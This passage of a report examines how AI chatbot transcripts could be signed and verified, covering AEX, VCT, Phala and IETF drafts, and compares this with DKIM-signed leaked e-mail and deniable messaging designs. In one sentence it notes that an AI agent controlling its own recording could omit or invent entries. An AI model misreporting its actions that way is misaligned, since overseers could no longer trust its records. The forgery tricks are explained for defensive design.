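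A subtler way to mislead readers is to invent earlier turns. With many APIs, the user's program resends the whole conversation with each new question, including the model's previous answers, and the program can make up those answers. The worker could send the question "Will the bill raise taxes?", an invented answer, "Yes, by $900 a year for a typical family", and a new question, "Are you sure?" The model may well reply "Yes, I'm sure." The provider would then sign that reply as the answer and the invented answer as part of the request. If a website displayed all four lines under one "verified" label, readers would think the model had come up with the $900 figure.

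The provider could solve this problem by flagging each earlier answer as one it produced or one the user supplied. To tell them apart, it could keep a record or have the program send back the signature on each earlier answer.

A signed count of regenerated answers would similarly expose someone who regenerated an answer fifty times in one chat, but not someone who opened fifty new chats instead.

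None of these fields helps if a thief gets the provider's secret key, since the thief can fill them in with anything. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), which proposes a signature much like AEX's, notes that the provider can declare a stolen key compromised, but this invalidates every answer signed with it, including the genuine ones. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a theft really happened, so a provider embarrassed by a signed answer could disown it by claiming the key was stolen.

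Flores suggests that a public log that can only be added to would help, but leaves it for future work. Such a log would at least show whether a provider reported a theft the day after an embarrassing answer appeared. Meanwhile, a journalist can check the signature on the day of publication and save the result with the provider's list of valid keys.

A dishonest provider can sign a sentence that no model wrote, or run a cheap model and sign a claim that an expensive one wrote the answer. Including the model version in what is signed makes the lie more specific but doesn't prevent it. Flores argues that a signature still helps, because the deceived person then has lasting proof of what the provider claimed. That proof is useful only if someone finds out by other means that the claim was false.

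Two other papers try to reduce how much readers must rely on the provider's word. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a proof that an answer was calculated using particular weights, hidden prompts and rules for picking tokens. The provider would commit to all of these in advance without publishing them, and anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer. This would prove much more than AEX does, but readers still couldn't see whether the hidden prompt was politically slanted. The proof also tolerates a small share of tokens that break the rules, so depending on the limit, a provider might be able to change a single "not" in a long answer.

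*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) covers the case where a provider denies that its model wrote something. The logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives the possible next tokens always lie on a high-dimensional ellipse, and each model has its own. Checking whether a set of numbers fits the ellipse takes little computation, but working out the ellipse without access to the model's internals is very hard. The paper describes a hypothetical law that would make providers give their ellipses to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied it, the third party could check the answer's probabilities against the ellipse and say who was right. But the user would need to have saved those probabilities, which chat apps don't normally show.

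Forgers can also set up a lookalike service on a domain that resembles OpenAI's, publish their own public key there and sign invented answers. The signatures would be mathematically valid, so Guan says finding a key is no reason to trust it, and software that checks signatures needs a list of trusted signers or a rule that the signer's domain must match the service. Extra fields don't prevent this either, because the lookalike service would fill them in itself.

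The easiest forgery is for the worker to edit the screenshot, add a green label reading "Signature verified by OpenAI" and post it. No signed field can prevent this, because it involves no cryptography. Readers are safe only if their own software checks the signature and displays the result outside the picture, as a browser shows a site's address outside the page. Many people will see the label and not check, just as they would with a screenshot of a shared page.

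### Signed answers already in use

Some smaller services already sign answers. Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature* says that every response from its EigenAI service has a signature over a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output. The service joins these four items without separators.

If the software follows that formula exactly, it has a weakness that AEX avoids by hashing the request and the answer separately. Suppose a user sends "Will the bill raise taxes? Yes, because" and the model continues with "the fuel tax goes up." The user could publish "Will the bill raise taxes?" as the question and "Yes, because the fuel tax goes up." as the answer. The signature would still match because the joined text is the same, even though the user wrote "Yes, because".

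*llm_sign*, a free software package, signs the request and the answer with the key that the provider's website already uses for secure connections. The provider doesn't have to set up a new system of keys and certificates, but anyone who steals the website's key can forge answers too. The package works with vLLM, a popular program for running open models, but so far only for answers that arrive all at once.

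Phala offers stronger evidence. It sends requests through a gateway that runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed report of the software running inside. For each exchange, the gateway signs a receipt containing hashes of the exact request and response.

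A full check starts with the attestation, which also identifies the gateway's keys. The checker then verifies the signature on the receipt, compares both hashes with the published text and examines the evidence that the gateway had verified the service running the model. This check gives readers evidence about the software, although they still have to trust the company that made the hardware. With AEX, they have to trust the provider's account of what happened on its servers.

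Phala acknowledges several limits. The gateway writes the receipt's entry about the model service, so the entry is unverified until someone checks the evidence behind it, and the amount of evidence varies by service. The attestation identifies the gateway's software, but the checker needs an independent list of approved versions to know whether to trust that software. Ordinary programs don't perform these checks. Fetching a receipt also requires the credentials used for the original request, so a politician who publishes a chat would have to publish the receipt too.

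### The "signatures" on Claude's and Gemini's reasoning

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that none issues a certificate that ties an answer to its input, the model's weights and the secure hardware it ran on. Ansari thinks such certificates still need years of research. AEX requires much less, since it involves neither the weights nor the hardware.

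The survey did find a field called "signature" in Anthropic's API and a similar one in Google's. These fields accompany the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Anthropic's field contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The user's program sends it back with the next question, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that Claude can continue from where it left off. AWS's *Thinking encryption* adds that the field is used to verify that the reasoning came from Claude.

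Despite its name, the field doesn't let readers check whether a conversation is genuine. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptographer's analysis of the field, found what appeared to be encrypted data with protection against tampering, but no digital signature. Readers therefore have no public key to check it with, and only someone with Anthropic's secret key can check it. Sending a politician's published copy to Anthropic's API wouldn't show whether it was genuine either. On several recent models, the API ignores the reasoning unless it comes from the account that created it or a linked one, and it answers anyway without an error message.

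Anthropic has nevertheless built something close to the flag for invented turns. Its *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now returns an error if a user sends back reasoning after changing the system prompt, the tools or the messages that came before it. This applies to all API users of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

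The check is meant to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, and it has gaps that would matter for published transcripts. It covers what came before a piece of reasoning, so it doesn't protect the answer that follows. A user can also ask the API to drop the affected reasoning, and the API then accepts the altered conversation. Still, the check shows that a large provider can tell at scale whether a user has rewritten part of a conversation. For the public to use it, Anthropic would have to report the result in a form outsiders could verify.

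### Why large providers don't sign chats

As of December 2026, no large provider appears to sign conversations in its consumer app. Some mark AI-generated material in other ways. PYMNTS's *Tech's Big Push to Make AI Content Traceable* reports that Anthropic puts an invisible watermark in text from Claude models launched since August 2. A watermark can suggest that Claude wrote a passage, but it doesn't record the question or prove that the wording is unchanged.

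Managing the keys is difficult, but the large companies have dealt with this elsewhere. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* says the company has attached signed records of origin to its images since 2024. Signing every chat would require far more signatures, but a separate signing service would need to receive only the hashes.

Providers' lack of a business reason to sign is probably a bigger obstacle. In the forum thread, someone told the programmer to explain why signing would make OpenAI more money than not signing. Signing might even cost the company money, because if a signed analysis from a well-known model is as trustworthy as a new one, people could share copies instead of each paying for their own. This could matter for expensive legal or technical reports, but hardly for a chat about a tax bill. A signature also gives users evidence against the provider when an answer does harm.

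Providers would benefit from signing their answers. When fake screenshots of AI Overviews spread in 2024, Google had to deny them one at a time, and readers had to take its word. If every user could get a signed copy of an answer, readers could ask anyone who posted a shocking screenshot for the signed copy. Signatures would also protect customers who reach a model through another company, and would make a provider's answers more useful in research, audits and court cases.

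There is no agreed standard for providers to adopt. Flores's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) is another Internet-Draft, which defines a file format for records of what AI agents did and said. The proposals differ even on basic choices such as what to sign. AEX puts the text into a standard form before hashing it, so the signature stays valid after harmless reformatting. Under Flores's proposal, the provider signs the exact bytes it sent, which is simpler, but even harmless reformatting makes the signature invalid.

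Signing every answer automatically would also expose people who never meant to publish their chats, because anyone who leaked one could prove it was real. AEX reduces this risk by having the provider sign only when the user's program asks. Flores lets a provider announce that it signs every answer, so that a missing signature is a warning. That warning is less reliable if the provider signs only on request, because an honest person who didn't think to ask will have no signature either.

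## VCT, a proposal to sign a whole conversation history

An AEX signature doesn't cover answers the user discarded or anything later in the chat. The campaign worker could publish an answer that the chatbot corrected two messages later, and the signature would still be valid.

In June 2026 Xing and colleagues proposed Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT), a system that keeps track of every branch of a chat. A chat branches whenever the user edits a question or regenerates an answer, so signing it as one long list would not be enough. After every change, the user's device and the provider both sign a short value that depends on every exchange in the user's account, including the abandoned ones.

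### From one exchange to a whole account

VCT treats a question and its answer as a single unit. The worker therefore can't move the "Yes" about a trucking company so that it follows the question about a typical family. For each exchange, the provider calculates:

exchange hash = hash(previous exchange's hash, question, answer, model settings, files, time)

The first exchange in a chat uses zero as the previous hash. As in AEX's chain, changing an early exchange changes all the later hashes. The formula has no field for the system prompt, custom instructions or memory, so the worker could still hide an instruction in any of these. Software that uses the formula also has to mark where the question ends and the answer begins, or it will have the same weakness as EigenAI's signatures.

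When the user regenerates an answer, the provider starts a second chain from the last exchange both versions share, so the conversation has two ends. The provider combines the hashes of all the ends into one value, the conversation root. It then combines the roots of all the user's conversations into the account root, which both sides sign along with the time.

VCT combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. The provider hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value is left.

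Take a conversation with four exchanges, in which the user later regenerates the third answer. As in the earlier toy examples, the hash comes from adding up the letters. For each exchange, the provider doubles the previous hash, adds the letters of the question and answer, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. (The toy version leaves out the settings, files and time.)

| Exchange | Letters | Calculation | Hash |
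|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Will the bill raise taxes?" "Probably not." | 385 | 2 × 0 + 385 = 385 | 22 |
| 2. "On fuel?" "Yes." | 122 | 2 × 22 + 122 = 166 | 1 |
| 3. "For a family?" "No." | 135 | 2 × 1 + 135 = 137 | 5 |
| 4. "For a trucker?" "Yes." | 185 | 2 × 5 + 185 = 195 | 30 |
| 3, regenerated. "For a family?" "Yes." | 155 | 2 × 1 + 155 = 157 | 25 |

The two ends are 30 and 25. To combine a pair, the provider doubles the left value, adds the right one, and takes the remainder after dividing by 33. Here 2 × 30 + 25 = 85, so the conversation root is 19. Suppose the account has three other conversations, with roots of 8, 27 and 14. The first pair, 19 and 8, gives 13, and the second pair, 27 and 14, gives 2. Combining 13 and 2 gives an account root of 28, which the user and the provider sign.

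The user's device needs to store only the latest account root with both signatures. When the user sends a new message, the provider returns the new root and enough hashes for the device to check that it follows from the old one. The device signs the new root only if the check succeeds, so the provider can't rewrite an old chat unnoticed.

VCT derives the user's signing key from the login password and a secret stored on the user's devices. This lets all the devices use the same key, but changing the password changes the key, and VCT has no procedure for replacing keys.

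### Proving one exchange without showing the rest

Suppose the user wants to prove that the exchange about the trucker is in the account. The user publishes the text of exchange 4 and four numbers: 5 (the hash of exchange 3), 25 (the other end), 8 (the neighboring conversation) and 2 (the other pair). A reader starts with the text and works upward:

- 2 × 5 + 185 = 195, which leaves 30
- 2 × 30 + 25 = 85, which leaves 19
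- 2 × 19 + 8 = 46, which leaves 13
- 2 × 13 + 2 = 28

The result matches the signed root. If the user had changed the trucker's "Yes" to "No", the calculation would have ended at 0. The reader sees none of the other messages. The proof stays short even for a big account, because doubling the number of conversations adds only one hash. With 1,000 conversations, it takes about ten hashes to get from the conversation root to the account root.

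The proof also gives the reader hints about what is missing. The previous hash is 5, not zero, so something came before this exchange. The proof includes the end of another branch, so the reader knows the user edited or regenerated something.

Proving an earlier exchange is harder. Only the ends of branches go into the tree, so a proof for exchange 3 has to continue through exchange 4. In the toy version, the reader would need only the number 185. But VCT's formula puts the full text of each exchange into the hash, so the user would have to publish exchange 4 to prove exchange 3. VCT could avoid this by hashing the text separately and putting only that hash into the chain. The user could then reveal the hash of exchange 4 and keep its text private.

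### What remains after deletion

When a user deletes a conversation, the provider doesn't remove its root from the tree. It replaces the root with a new value:

deletion mark = hash("DEL_SESSION", old conversation root, time of deletion)

The provider then erases or hides the text, as the law requires. The mark doesn't reveal the conversation's contents, but someone who kept a complete copy could recalculate the old root, then the mark, and show that the conversation had been in the account.

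VCT could help when a politician posts a screenshot and then deletes the chat, but only if somebody has saved the whole conversation, including every branch and the exact times. A screenshot of one answer would not be enough to recalculate the root.

The same feature reduces privacy. VCT keeps a permanent record even after a user deletes a chat, and that record could help prove a leaked copy genuine. Unlike AEX, which works only on request, VCT covers every chat in the account, and the user signs too. Xing and colleagues intend this. They note that some messaging protocols give users deniability, and that VCT needs the opposite so that its records can serve as evidence. Users also can't delete a single exchange, so someone who pastes in a password by mistake has to delete the whole conversation.

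### Several devices and a dishonest provider

If someone continues the same conversation on a phone and a laptop before the two have synchronized, VCT keeps the continuations as separate branches. Deletion follows stricter rules, because otherwise the phone could continue a chat that the laptop had just deleted. A device can delete a conversation only if it has the latest account root, and every other device must accept the deletion before adding anything.

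A user with two devices can also catch a provider that shows each device a different history. Suppose the provider leaves an embarrassing answer out of the version it sends to the phone. The user pauses chatting while the phone and laptop synchronize with the provider and then send each other their latest account roots over an encrypted connection that the provider can't read. If the roots differ, the devices have two conflicting histories that the provider signed.

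The provider might try to add a missing message to the phone's history before the devices compare histories. VCT prevents this by having the phone reject any message that should have arrived in an earlier synchronization. For example, if the phone synchronizes at 10:00 and receives a history signed at 9:30, it will later reject a message from 9:45 that the provider held back at that time.

VCT's test for outsiders can produce false accusations. It treats any two different account roots with valid signatures as proof that the provider showed two histories. But the root changes with every message, so an ordinary user soon has hundreds of such pairs. A user could present Monday's root and Tuesday's root and accuse an honest provider. The provider could defend itself by showing the steps from one root to the other, which VCT requires it to keep, but the test doesn't involve checking them.

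A user with only one device has nothing to compare. None of this protects readers if the user and the provider work together, because they hold both keys between them. Xing and colleagues leave that case out of their security analysis.

### What a shared excerpt leaves out

To publish part of a chat, the user picks the exchanges to share. The provider proves to the user's device that these exchanges belong to the account, then links them in a new chain of their own. Both sides sign the end of the new chain. Readers receive the chosen exchanges, the end of the chain, the time and the two signatures, and can check them all without contacting the provider. Unlike a shared ChatGPT link, the excerpt remains valid if the user later deletes the original chat.

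But the excerpt doesn't show what the user left out. The worker could share only the regenerated exchange, "For a family?" "Yes." Both signatures would be valid, and readers would not learn that the chatbot had first answered "No". The new chain isn't connected to the rest of the conversation, so it lacks even the two hints in the full proof. Each exchange does include when it was created, and a long gap between two of them might make a careful reader suspicious.

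Xing and colleagues say that recipients can detect omissions. This is true if someone removes an exchange after both sides have signed, as when a provider drops one while making a PDF. But they designed the sharing protocol mainly to stop a provider from tampering with what the user chose to share. They treat the user's own cuts as legitimate, although those cuts are the bigger worry in a politician's transcript.

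### What a "two of nine exchanges shown" notice would require

A notice such as "two of nine exchanges shown" would solve much of this problem, as long as the worker can't choose the numbers. The easiest way to prevent that is for the provider to count the exchanges and include both numbers in what it signs. Readers would have to trust the provider's count, but they already trust the provider to report the words accurately, and it has little reason to help a stranger hide part of a conversation.

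The provider could also put every exchange into the Merkle tree, instead of only the ends of branches, and sign the number of exchanges along with the root. The worker would then publish two exchanges in full and seven hashes in place of the others. Readers could recalculate the root and see how many exchanges were missing and where. Each hash would need to include a random number that stays secret for the hidden exchanges, so readers couldn't identify a short one by guessing.

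The count has to include abandoned branches. In the toy conversation, "one of four exchanges shown" would be accurate for the main chain but omit the regenerated answer. "One of five, including one regenerated answer" would be better. The notice must also be compulsory, because a worker with something to hide would leave out an optional one.

A person could get around even a compulsory notice, or a signed count of regenerated answers, by opening fifty new chats and publishing one, which would be accurately marked "one of one". A count for the whole account would reveal the other 49, but it would also show the public how much the person uses the chatbot.

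With a different kind of tree, the worker could prove a narrower claim, that a question appears only once in an account, while revealing less of the history. The provider would sort all the exchanges in the account by the hash of the question, which would put identical questions next to each other. The worker would then reveal the hashes on either side of the question. But this proof would miss a repeat with an added comma, because its different hash would put it elsewhere in the tree, and it would miss a repeat from a second account.

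### How the prototype performed

Xing and colleagues wrote a prototype in Python and ran each test 50 times on a single computer. The table gives average times in milliseconds.

| Task | Almost empty account | 100 conversations, very short texts | 20 conversations, about 21 KB per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding to or deleting a conversation | about 0.3 | about 7 | about 9 |
| Merging changes from several devices | about 0.3 | 18.5 | 58.3 |
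| Comparing two devices' account roots | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Checking a shared excerpt | 0.17 | about 0.24 | 1.52 |

Most tasks took a few milliseconds or less. Users would not notice these delays, because a chatbot often takes several seconds to answer. The hashes and signatures for the 20 conversations took up 20,896 bytes. This added only 0.9 percent to the storage when the texts were a realistic length of about 21 KB per exchange, but it was three times the size of the text when the test messages were about 41 bytes.

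These times don't include time spent on the network, the model or the disk. In practice, the provider and the device would have to send each other extra data after every message, and the device would have to be online to sign. The largest test account had 500 exchanges, and nobody has tested VCT with millions of people chatting at once or with an account that has been in use for years. But the prototype recalculates much more of the tree than it needs to, so a version that avoids this should be faster.

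The prototype also passed all of its security tests, which included altered excerpts, false signatures and conflicting histories, but these covered only attacks the designers had thought of. A test in which a user presents two ordinary account roots as evidence against an honest provider would probably have exposed the problem described above.

### The Internet-Drafts of 2026

No large provider appears to have adopted VCT. Several Internet-Drafts from 2026 are less ambitious but are meant to give different companies a common format.

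The file format by Birkholz and colleagues can store more than VCT's exchanges do. Besides the messages, it can hold the tools an AI agent used, what they returned, the model's reasoning and events such as a change to the system prompt. If the worker's chatbot had read a slanted web page before answering, a full record would include that page. Each message can also include a reference to the one it follows, so software can rebuild the branches. If the referenced message were missing, readers could tell that something had been cut, but this field is optional.

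Whoever makes the record signs it as a whole, so the signature can't reveal changes made before signing. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent that controls its own recording can leave things out or make things up. A campaign whose own software makes the record can do the same. A record signed by the provider would be much stronger evidence.

Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them. The first version of this draft was due to expire on August 29, 2026, and Birkholz and colleagues issued a second version dated August 31. Its file name still includes Birkholz's name rather than a working group's, which suggests that no group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) had adopted it by then.

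In slides for an IETF meeting in March, Birkholz and colleagues asked for a new working group to take on the work or, failing that, a place in the existing group for vCon, a file format for recorded conversations such as phone calls. A companion draft on the IETF website now describes how to put the records inside vCon files. According to slides for a later IETF meeting, users could then remove a single entry that contains personal data and keep the rest. This would make it easier to publish a conversation without exposing everything in it, but readers would need to see where the user had removed something. IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* lists two other drafts that cite Birkholz's draft, one on auditing AI agents and one on witnessed records of what they do.

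*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) describes a narrower proposal for companies that filter requests before they reach a model. The company signs a receipt containing a hash of the request, the model's name and whether the company let the request through. The receipt has no hash of the answer, so readers could not use it to check what a chatbot wrote. Receipts can be linked in a chain, but Chueayen says "detecting omission requires evidence outside this format", such as a record that someone else keeps. The draft expires on February 9, 2027, and is meant to inform, not to become a standard.

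Chueayen also mentions three related drafts. The most useful for checking a published answer is the Attested Inference Receipt, which combines the model's identity and hashes of the input and output with evidence from secure hardware. It covers a single run of the model, so, like an AEX signature, it can't reveal discarded answers.

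## Signed e-mail and what it did to the privacy of leaked messages

No large chatbot provider signs its users' chats, but e-mail companies have signed private messages by default for years, Google since at least 2012. Engineers designed the signatures to stop spam, and hardly anyone considered what would happen when somebody stole a signed message. Strangers can prove that such a message is genuine, even many years later. E-mail is therefore the best evidence of what might happen if a company like OpenAI signed every chat.

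### How a mail server signs a message

Early e-mail relied on trust, so spammers could write any name and address in the "From" line. DKIM, short for DomainKeys Identified Mail, lets the receiving server check where a message came from. Specter, Park and Green, in *KeyForge*, describe three steps:

- The company that runs the sender's mail server makes a pair of keys. It publishes the public one in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domains such as gmail.com.
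- The server signs each outgoing message with the secret key. It puts the signature in the message's headers, which mail programs normally hide, along with directions for finding the public key.
- The receiving server looks up the public key and checks the signature.

Levine (2016) explains in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered* that the server makes one hash of the body and another of headers such as the subject and date. Changing the body or any of those headers makes the check fail.

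An outsider can repeat the third step years later with the message's raw file and the right public key. A screenshot or printout won't work because it lacks the signature. Companies replace their keys from time to time, but other people keep copies of the old ones. The cryptographer Matthew Green gives an example in *Ok Google*, a November 2020 post on the blog Cryptography Engineering. Google used a single key from 2012 to 2016, and the security researcher Robert Graham used a saved copy of it to check a 2015 message in 2020.

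The mail company adds the signature, not the person who wrote the message. Callas (2016), one of DKIM's designers, warned in the same discussion as Levine that someone with an account on a mail system can forge a message from another user and still get it signed. Someone who steals a password can also send signed messages.

### The Podesta e-mails

In 2016 WikiLeaks published e-mails that hackers had stolen from the Google account of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Readers had little reason to trust the source, so WikiLeaks showed on each message's page whether its signature was valid.

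One message suggested that Donna Brazile, who by then led the Democratic National Committee, had passed a CNN debate question to the campaign in advance. Asked about it on television, she said, "I have seen so many doctored emails," according to Fox News' *Donna Brazile on claims Democrats incited campaign violence*. Graham tested this claim on his blog, Errata Security (2016). He opened the raw message in an ordinary mail program with an add-on that checks DKIM, and the signature was valid. When he added "MAKE AMERICA GREAT AGAIN" to the top of the message, the check failed.

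The signature came from the campaign's domain, hillaryclinton.com, so it proved what the campaign's server had sent. When a signed message quotes an earlier one, the signature doesn't show that the quotation is accurate. A signed chat can contain invented turns for the same reason.

Another message claimed that Clinton had picked Tim Kaine as her running mate a year before the announcement. Its signature was also valid, but PolitiFact pointed out that a valid signature didn't show whether the writer's information was correct. Kaine denied knowing about the choice in advance.

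Of the 43,526 messages in the first 26 batches, 10,357 (about 24 percent) passed the check. The rest could still be genuine. PolitiFact notes that many of the messages sent to Podesta had no signature. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, which also verified the Brazile message, explains that changing a single character, even in an attachment or invisible formatting, can make a genuine message fail. Virus filters sometimes make such changes.

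### The Hunter Biden laptop files

In 2021 The Washington Post obtained a hard drive that supposedly held data from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the president's son. The newspaper asked Green and another security expert, Jake Williams, to examine it separately. Its article *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) reports that they verified nearly 22,000 of almost 129,000 e-mails, or about 17 percent.

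*What that Report Purportedly Authenticating the “Hunter Biden” “Laptop” Really Said* (2022), a post on the partisan blog emptywheel, quotes the newspaper's main story at length. According to those extracts, other people had added files to the drive, some of them long after the FBI had taken the laptop, and careless handling had destroyed logs that might have revealed tampering. The experts found no clear evidence of tampering but couldn't rule it out.

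Investigators normally rely on a record of everyone who has handled the evidence. A signed e-mail can be checked without one, because the people who handled the drive didn't have Google's secret key. Hunter Biden's lawyer told CBS News that people were using "infected and distorted data" to spread disinformation. That claim is hard to believe about the 22,000 verified messages, but the signatures can't verify the other files.

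The verified messages included some about Hunter Biden's dealings with a Chinese energy company that paid him nearly $5 million. But the experts could not verify a signature on the most famous message on the drive, which many people read as calling Joe Biden "the big guy" and suggesting a share of a business deal for him.

Green and Williams were also more cautious about signed messages from Burisma, a Ukrainian company on whose board Hunter Biden sat. A security firm had reported that hackers broke into Burisma, and the hackers could have used its systems to sign forgeries. The two experts thought the messages were probably genuine, and that this kind of forgery was much less likely for messages signed by Google. The newspaper also looked for outside confirmation of the e-mails it wrote about. For example, Swedish government records matched messages about an office that Hunter Biden rented.

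### Epstein's mailbox and the FBI director's

In September 2025 Bloomberg published stories based on thousands of e-mails from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein's Yahoo account. DKIM signatures confirmed about 45 percent of the messages from 2013 to 2022. The share rose from about 20 percent in 2013 to nearly two-thirds by 2020 as more mail servers adopted DKIM. The reporters said they could not confirm many older messages because the account was busiest before such checks were common (quoted in Roush, 2025, *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails*).

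Bloomberg News (2025) found no meaningful evidence of fakes, but found evidence that somebody had deleted some of the e-mails. The signatures on the remaining messages couldn't show what the missing ones contained.

DDoSecrets, a group that publishes leaks, received a similar collection from the same mailbox. According to beSpacific, DDoSecrets at first gave the collection only to journalists and researchers it had verified, because the messages could identify victims who had never been named publicly. Blacking out a victim's name in the signed text breaks the DKIM signature, so a publisher has to choose between protecting the victim and letting readers check the message for themselves.

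In March 2026 a pro-Iranian group called Handala published photographs and documents from a personal account of Kash Patel, the director of the FBI. Fortune (2026) reported that many of them appeared to be more than ten years old. Engadget's *Kash Patel's personal email account was accessed by hackers linked to Iran* reports that the technology site TechCrunch found signatures linking several of the e-mails to Patel's account. The FBI confirmed the hack, but the signatures would have made the hackers' claim believable even if it had refused to comment.

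### Green's case for publishing old keys

Green thinks mail companies should end this kind of proof, even though he used it on the Hunter Biden files. He argues in Cryptography Engineering that DKIM's purpose is to let a receiving server check that a message is genuine when it arrives, usually within minutes or hours. After that, the signature has no further use against spam, but it stays in the mailbox.

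Green then argues that the leftover signature rewards crime. Someone who guesses a password today gets years of old messages along with proof that they are real, and that proof makes the messages more useful for blackmail. Customers never asked their mail company for this proof, and people who want to sign a message can use other tools.

Google could fix this by replacing its signing key every few weeks and publishing the old secret key. The toy signature from the beginning of the report shows why this works. Its secret key was 7, its public key was 3, and the signer divided by 33 and kept the remainder. Once the 7 is public, anyone can sign "The bill doubles taxes". The letters add up to 215, which gives a hash of 17. Raising 17 to the 7th power and dividing by 33 leaves 8, so the forged signature is 8. A reader who checks it computes 8³ = 512 and divides by 33, which leaves 17. This matches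 the hash, so the forgery passes. Since anyone could have made the signature, it no longer proves that the message is genuine.

The claim about incentives is the weakest part of the argument. Green gives no example of a blackmailer who succeeded because of a DKIM signature, and Specter and colleagues accept that the theft of the Democrats' e-mails might have happened without DKIM. Many people also believe leaked messages without any proof. But editors often want proof before they publish, so a signature can help a thief reach a much larger audience. Green lists several newsrooms that relied on DKIM, including ProPublica in 2017 and the Associated Press in 2018.

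The main argument against publishing the keys is that the public benefits when it can verify leaks. Without the signature on the debate message, voters would have had to choose between WikiLeaks' word and Brazile's. Publishing the keys would make disputes like the one over the "big guy" message more common, and politicians could more easily dismiss genuine messages as fakes.

Green replies that the same proof can be used against anyone, including people whose messages are of no public interest. Specter and colleagues add that journalists can still investigate individual documents, as they did with handwritten letters. Such investigation is possible but takes a lot of work, and some messages have no outside records to check against. Green's proposal would protect a very large number of ordinary people but make political reporting significantly harder.

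Publishing the signing key would also leave recent leaks checkable. If a newspaper received a stolen message before the mail company published the key, it could record the message's hash with a public timestamping service and later prove that it had the signed message before the key was public. A hacker who watches an account continuously could do the same. Green accepts this because his main concern is thieves who copy years of old mail at once.

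A few people already publish their old keys. The personal blog rya.nc describes a script that has replaced the keys for its author's domain every day for more than three years. In *DKIM*, diziet (2023) released a free tool that does the same for other mail servers. DKIM's successor, DKIM2, may make more leaked mail provable. The mail software company Stalwart describes a draft of DKIM2 with a "verifiable chain of custody that survives forwarding", so forwarded messages that fail the check today might pass it under DKIM2.

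### Designs that keep messages deniable

Deniability means nobody can prove to outsiders that a leaked message is genuine. The people in the conversation can still trust each other's messages. Off-the-Record Messaging (OTR), a system for encrypted chat, provides both with a key the two people share. The sender's software uses the key to calculate a short code for each message, and the recipient's software calculates it again. If the codes match, the recipient knows the message came from the other person, because nobody else has the key. An outsider can't be sure, because the recipient could have invented the message and calculated the code. OTR also publishes each key once it is no longer needed, so anyone could have made the codes after that.

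Sharing a key doesn't work well for ordinary e-mail, because the two sides have to exchange data first, and a mail server often passes a message along without knowing which server will receive it last. Specter and colleagues therefore designed KeyForge, which keeps DKIM's one-way signatures but makes them expire.

Under KeyForge, a mail company has one long-lasting public key and a different secret key for each short period. After a delay, it publishes the secret keys for the periods that have passed. It arranges the keys in a tree so that it doesn't have to publish each one separately. If each period lasts 15 minutes, publishing one key for a whole day could let anyone calculate all 96 keys for that day. Replacing DKIM keys this often would be impractical because the company would have to constantly update the DNS, where old entries can linger. KeyForge also signs faster than DKIM does with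 a 2,048-bit key and adds 42 percent less data to each message.

A hacker who publishes a message before its key expires can still prove it is genuine. An extended version, KeyForge+, addresses this by letting users request forged messages addressed to themselves. A hacker with continuous access to an account could request forgeries too, so outsiders have no reason to believe the hacker's messages. The forgeries can't be used for spam because they go only to the person who requested them. But KeyForge+ requires more communication between servers, and Specter and colleagues consider the basic version more realistic.

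Message franking is a compromise that Facebook developed for encrypted chats, which the company can't read. Users still need a way to report abuse, and the company needs to know that they haven't made it up. In simplified form, the sender's app and the company's server each add a value to the message:

seal = hash(message, random number)

stamp = code(company's secret key, seal, sender, recipient, time)

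The random number travels inside the encrypted message, so the company sees the seal but can't work out the text. To report a message, the recipient sends the company the text, the random number and the stamp. The company recalculates the seal and the stamp to check whether the sender sent that text. It doesn't have to store the message to do this. Outsiders can't check the stamp because they don't have the company's secret key.

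### What each design would mean for AI chats

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal problems and political doubts, and a stolen account may contain years of these conversations. A provider could sign every conversation, sign only when the user asks, publish its old signing keys, or confirm chats itself, as in message franking. The table shows how each choice would affect four people.

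| | Politician publishing a chat | Leaker with someone else's chat | Blackmailed user | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign everything | Can prove it at any time | Can prove it at any time | Can't plausibly deny it | Can check published and leaked chats |
| Sign on request | Can prove it after asking for a signature | Usually has no proof | Can deny most chats | Can check few leaks |
| Publish old keys | Can prove it while it is recent | Has to act before the key expires | Can deny older chats | Has to check quickly and save the result |
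| Provider confirms | Needs the provider's help | Has no proof if the provider refuses | Depends on whom the provider answers | Has to trust the provider |

Signing every AI conversation would let thieves prove that stolen chats are genuine, as signatures already do for stolen e-mail. Suppose a candidate asked a chatbot about treatment for alcoholism two years ago and a thief now copies the chat. The candidate can say that anyone could have typed it into a browser, but that denial fails if the chat is signed. A thief who gets into an account today can already create a shared link as proof. The candidate can delete that link, but nobody can take back a signature that the thief has copied.

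A signed chat could reveal less than a signed e-mail, because the provider doesn't have to include the user's name. A basic AEX signature proves that someone had the conversation, but not who. This protection is limited, since people often mention their jobs, families and home towns. VCT protects privacy less, because users sign their own histories.

Signing everything would also help people expose wrongdoing. If a minister's aide leaked a chat in which the minister asked how to hide a payment, a signature would show that the aide hadn't invented the text. Reporters would still need evidence that the minister had typed the question.

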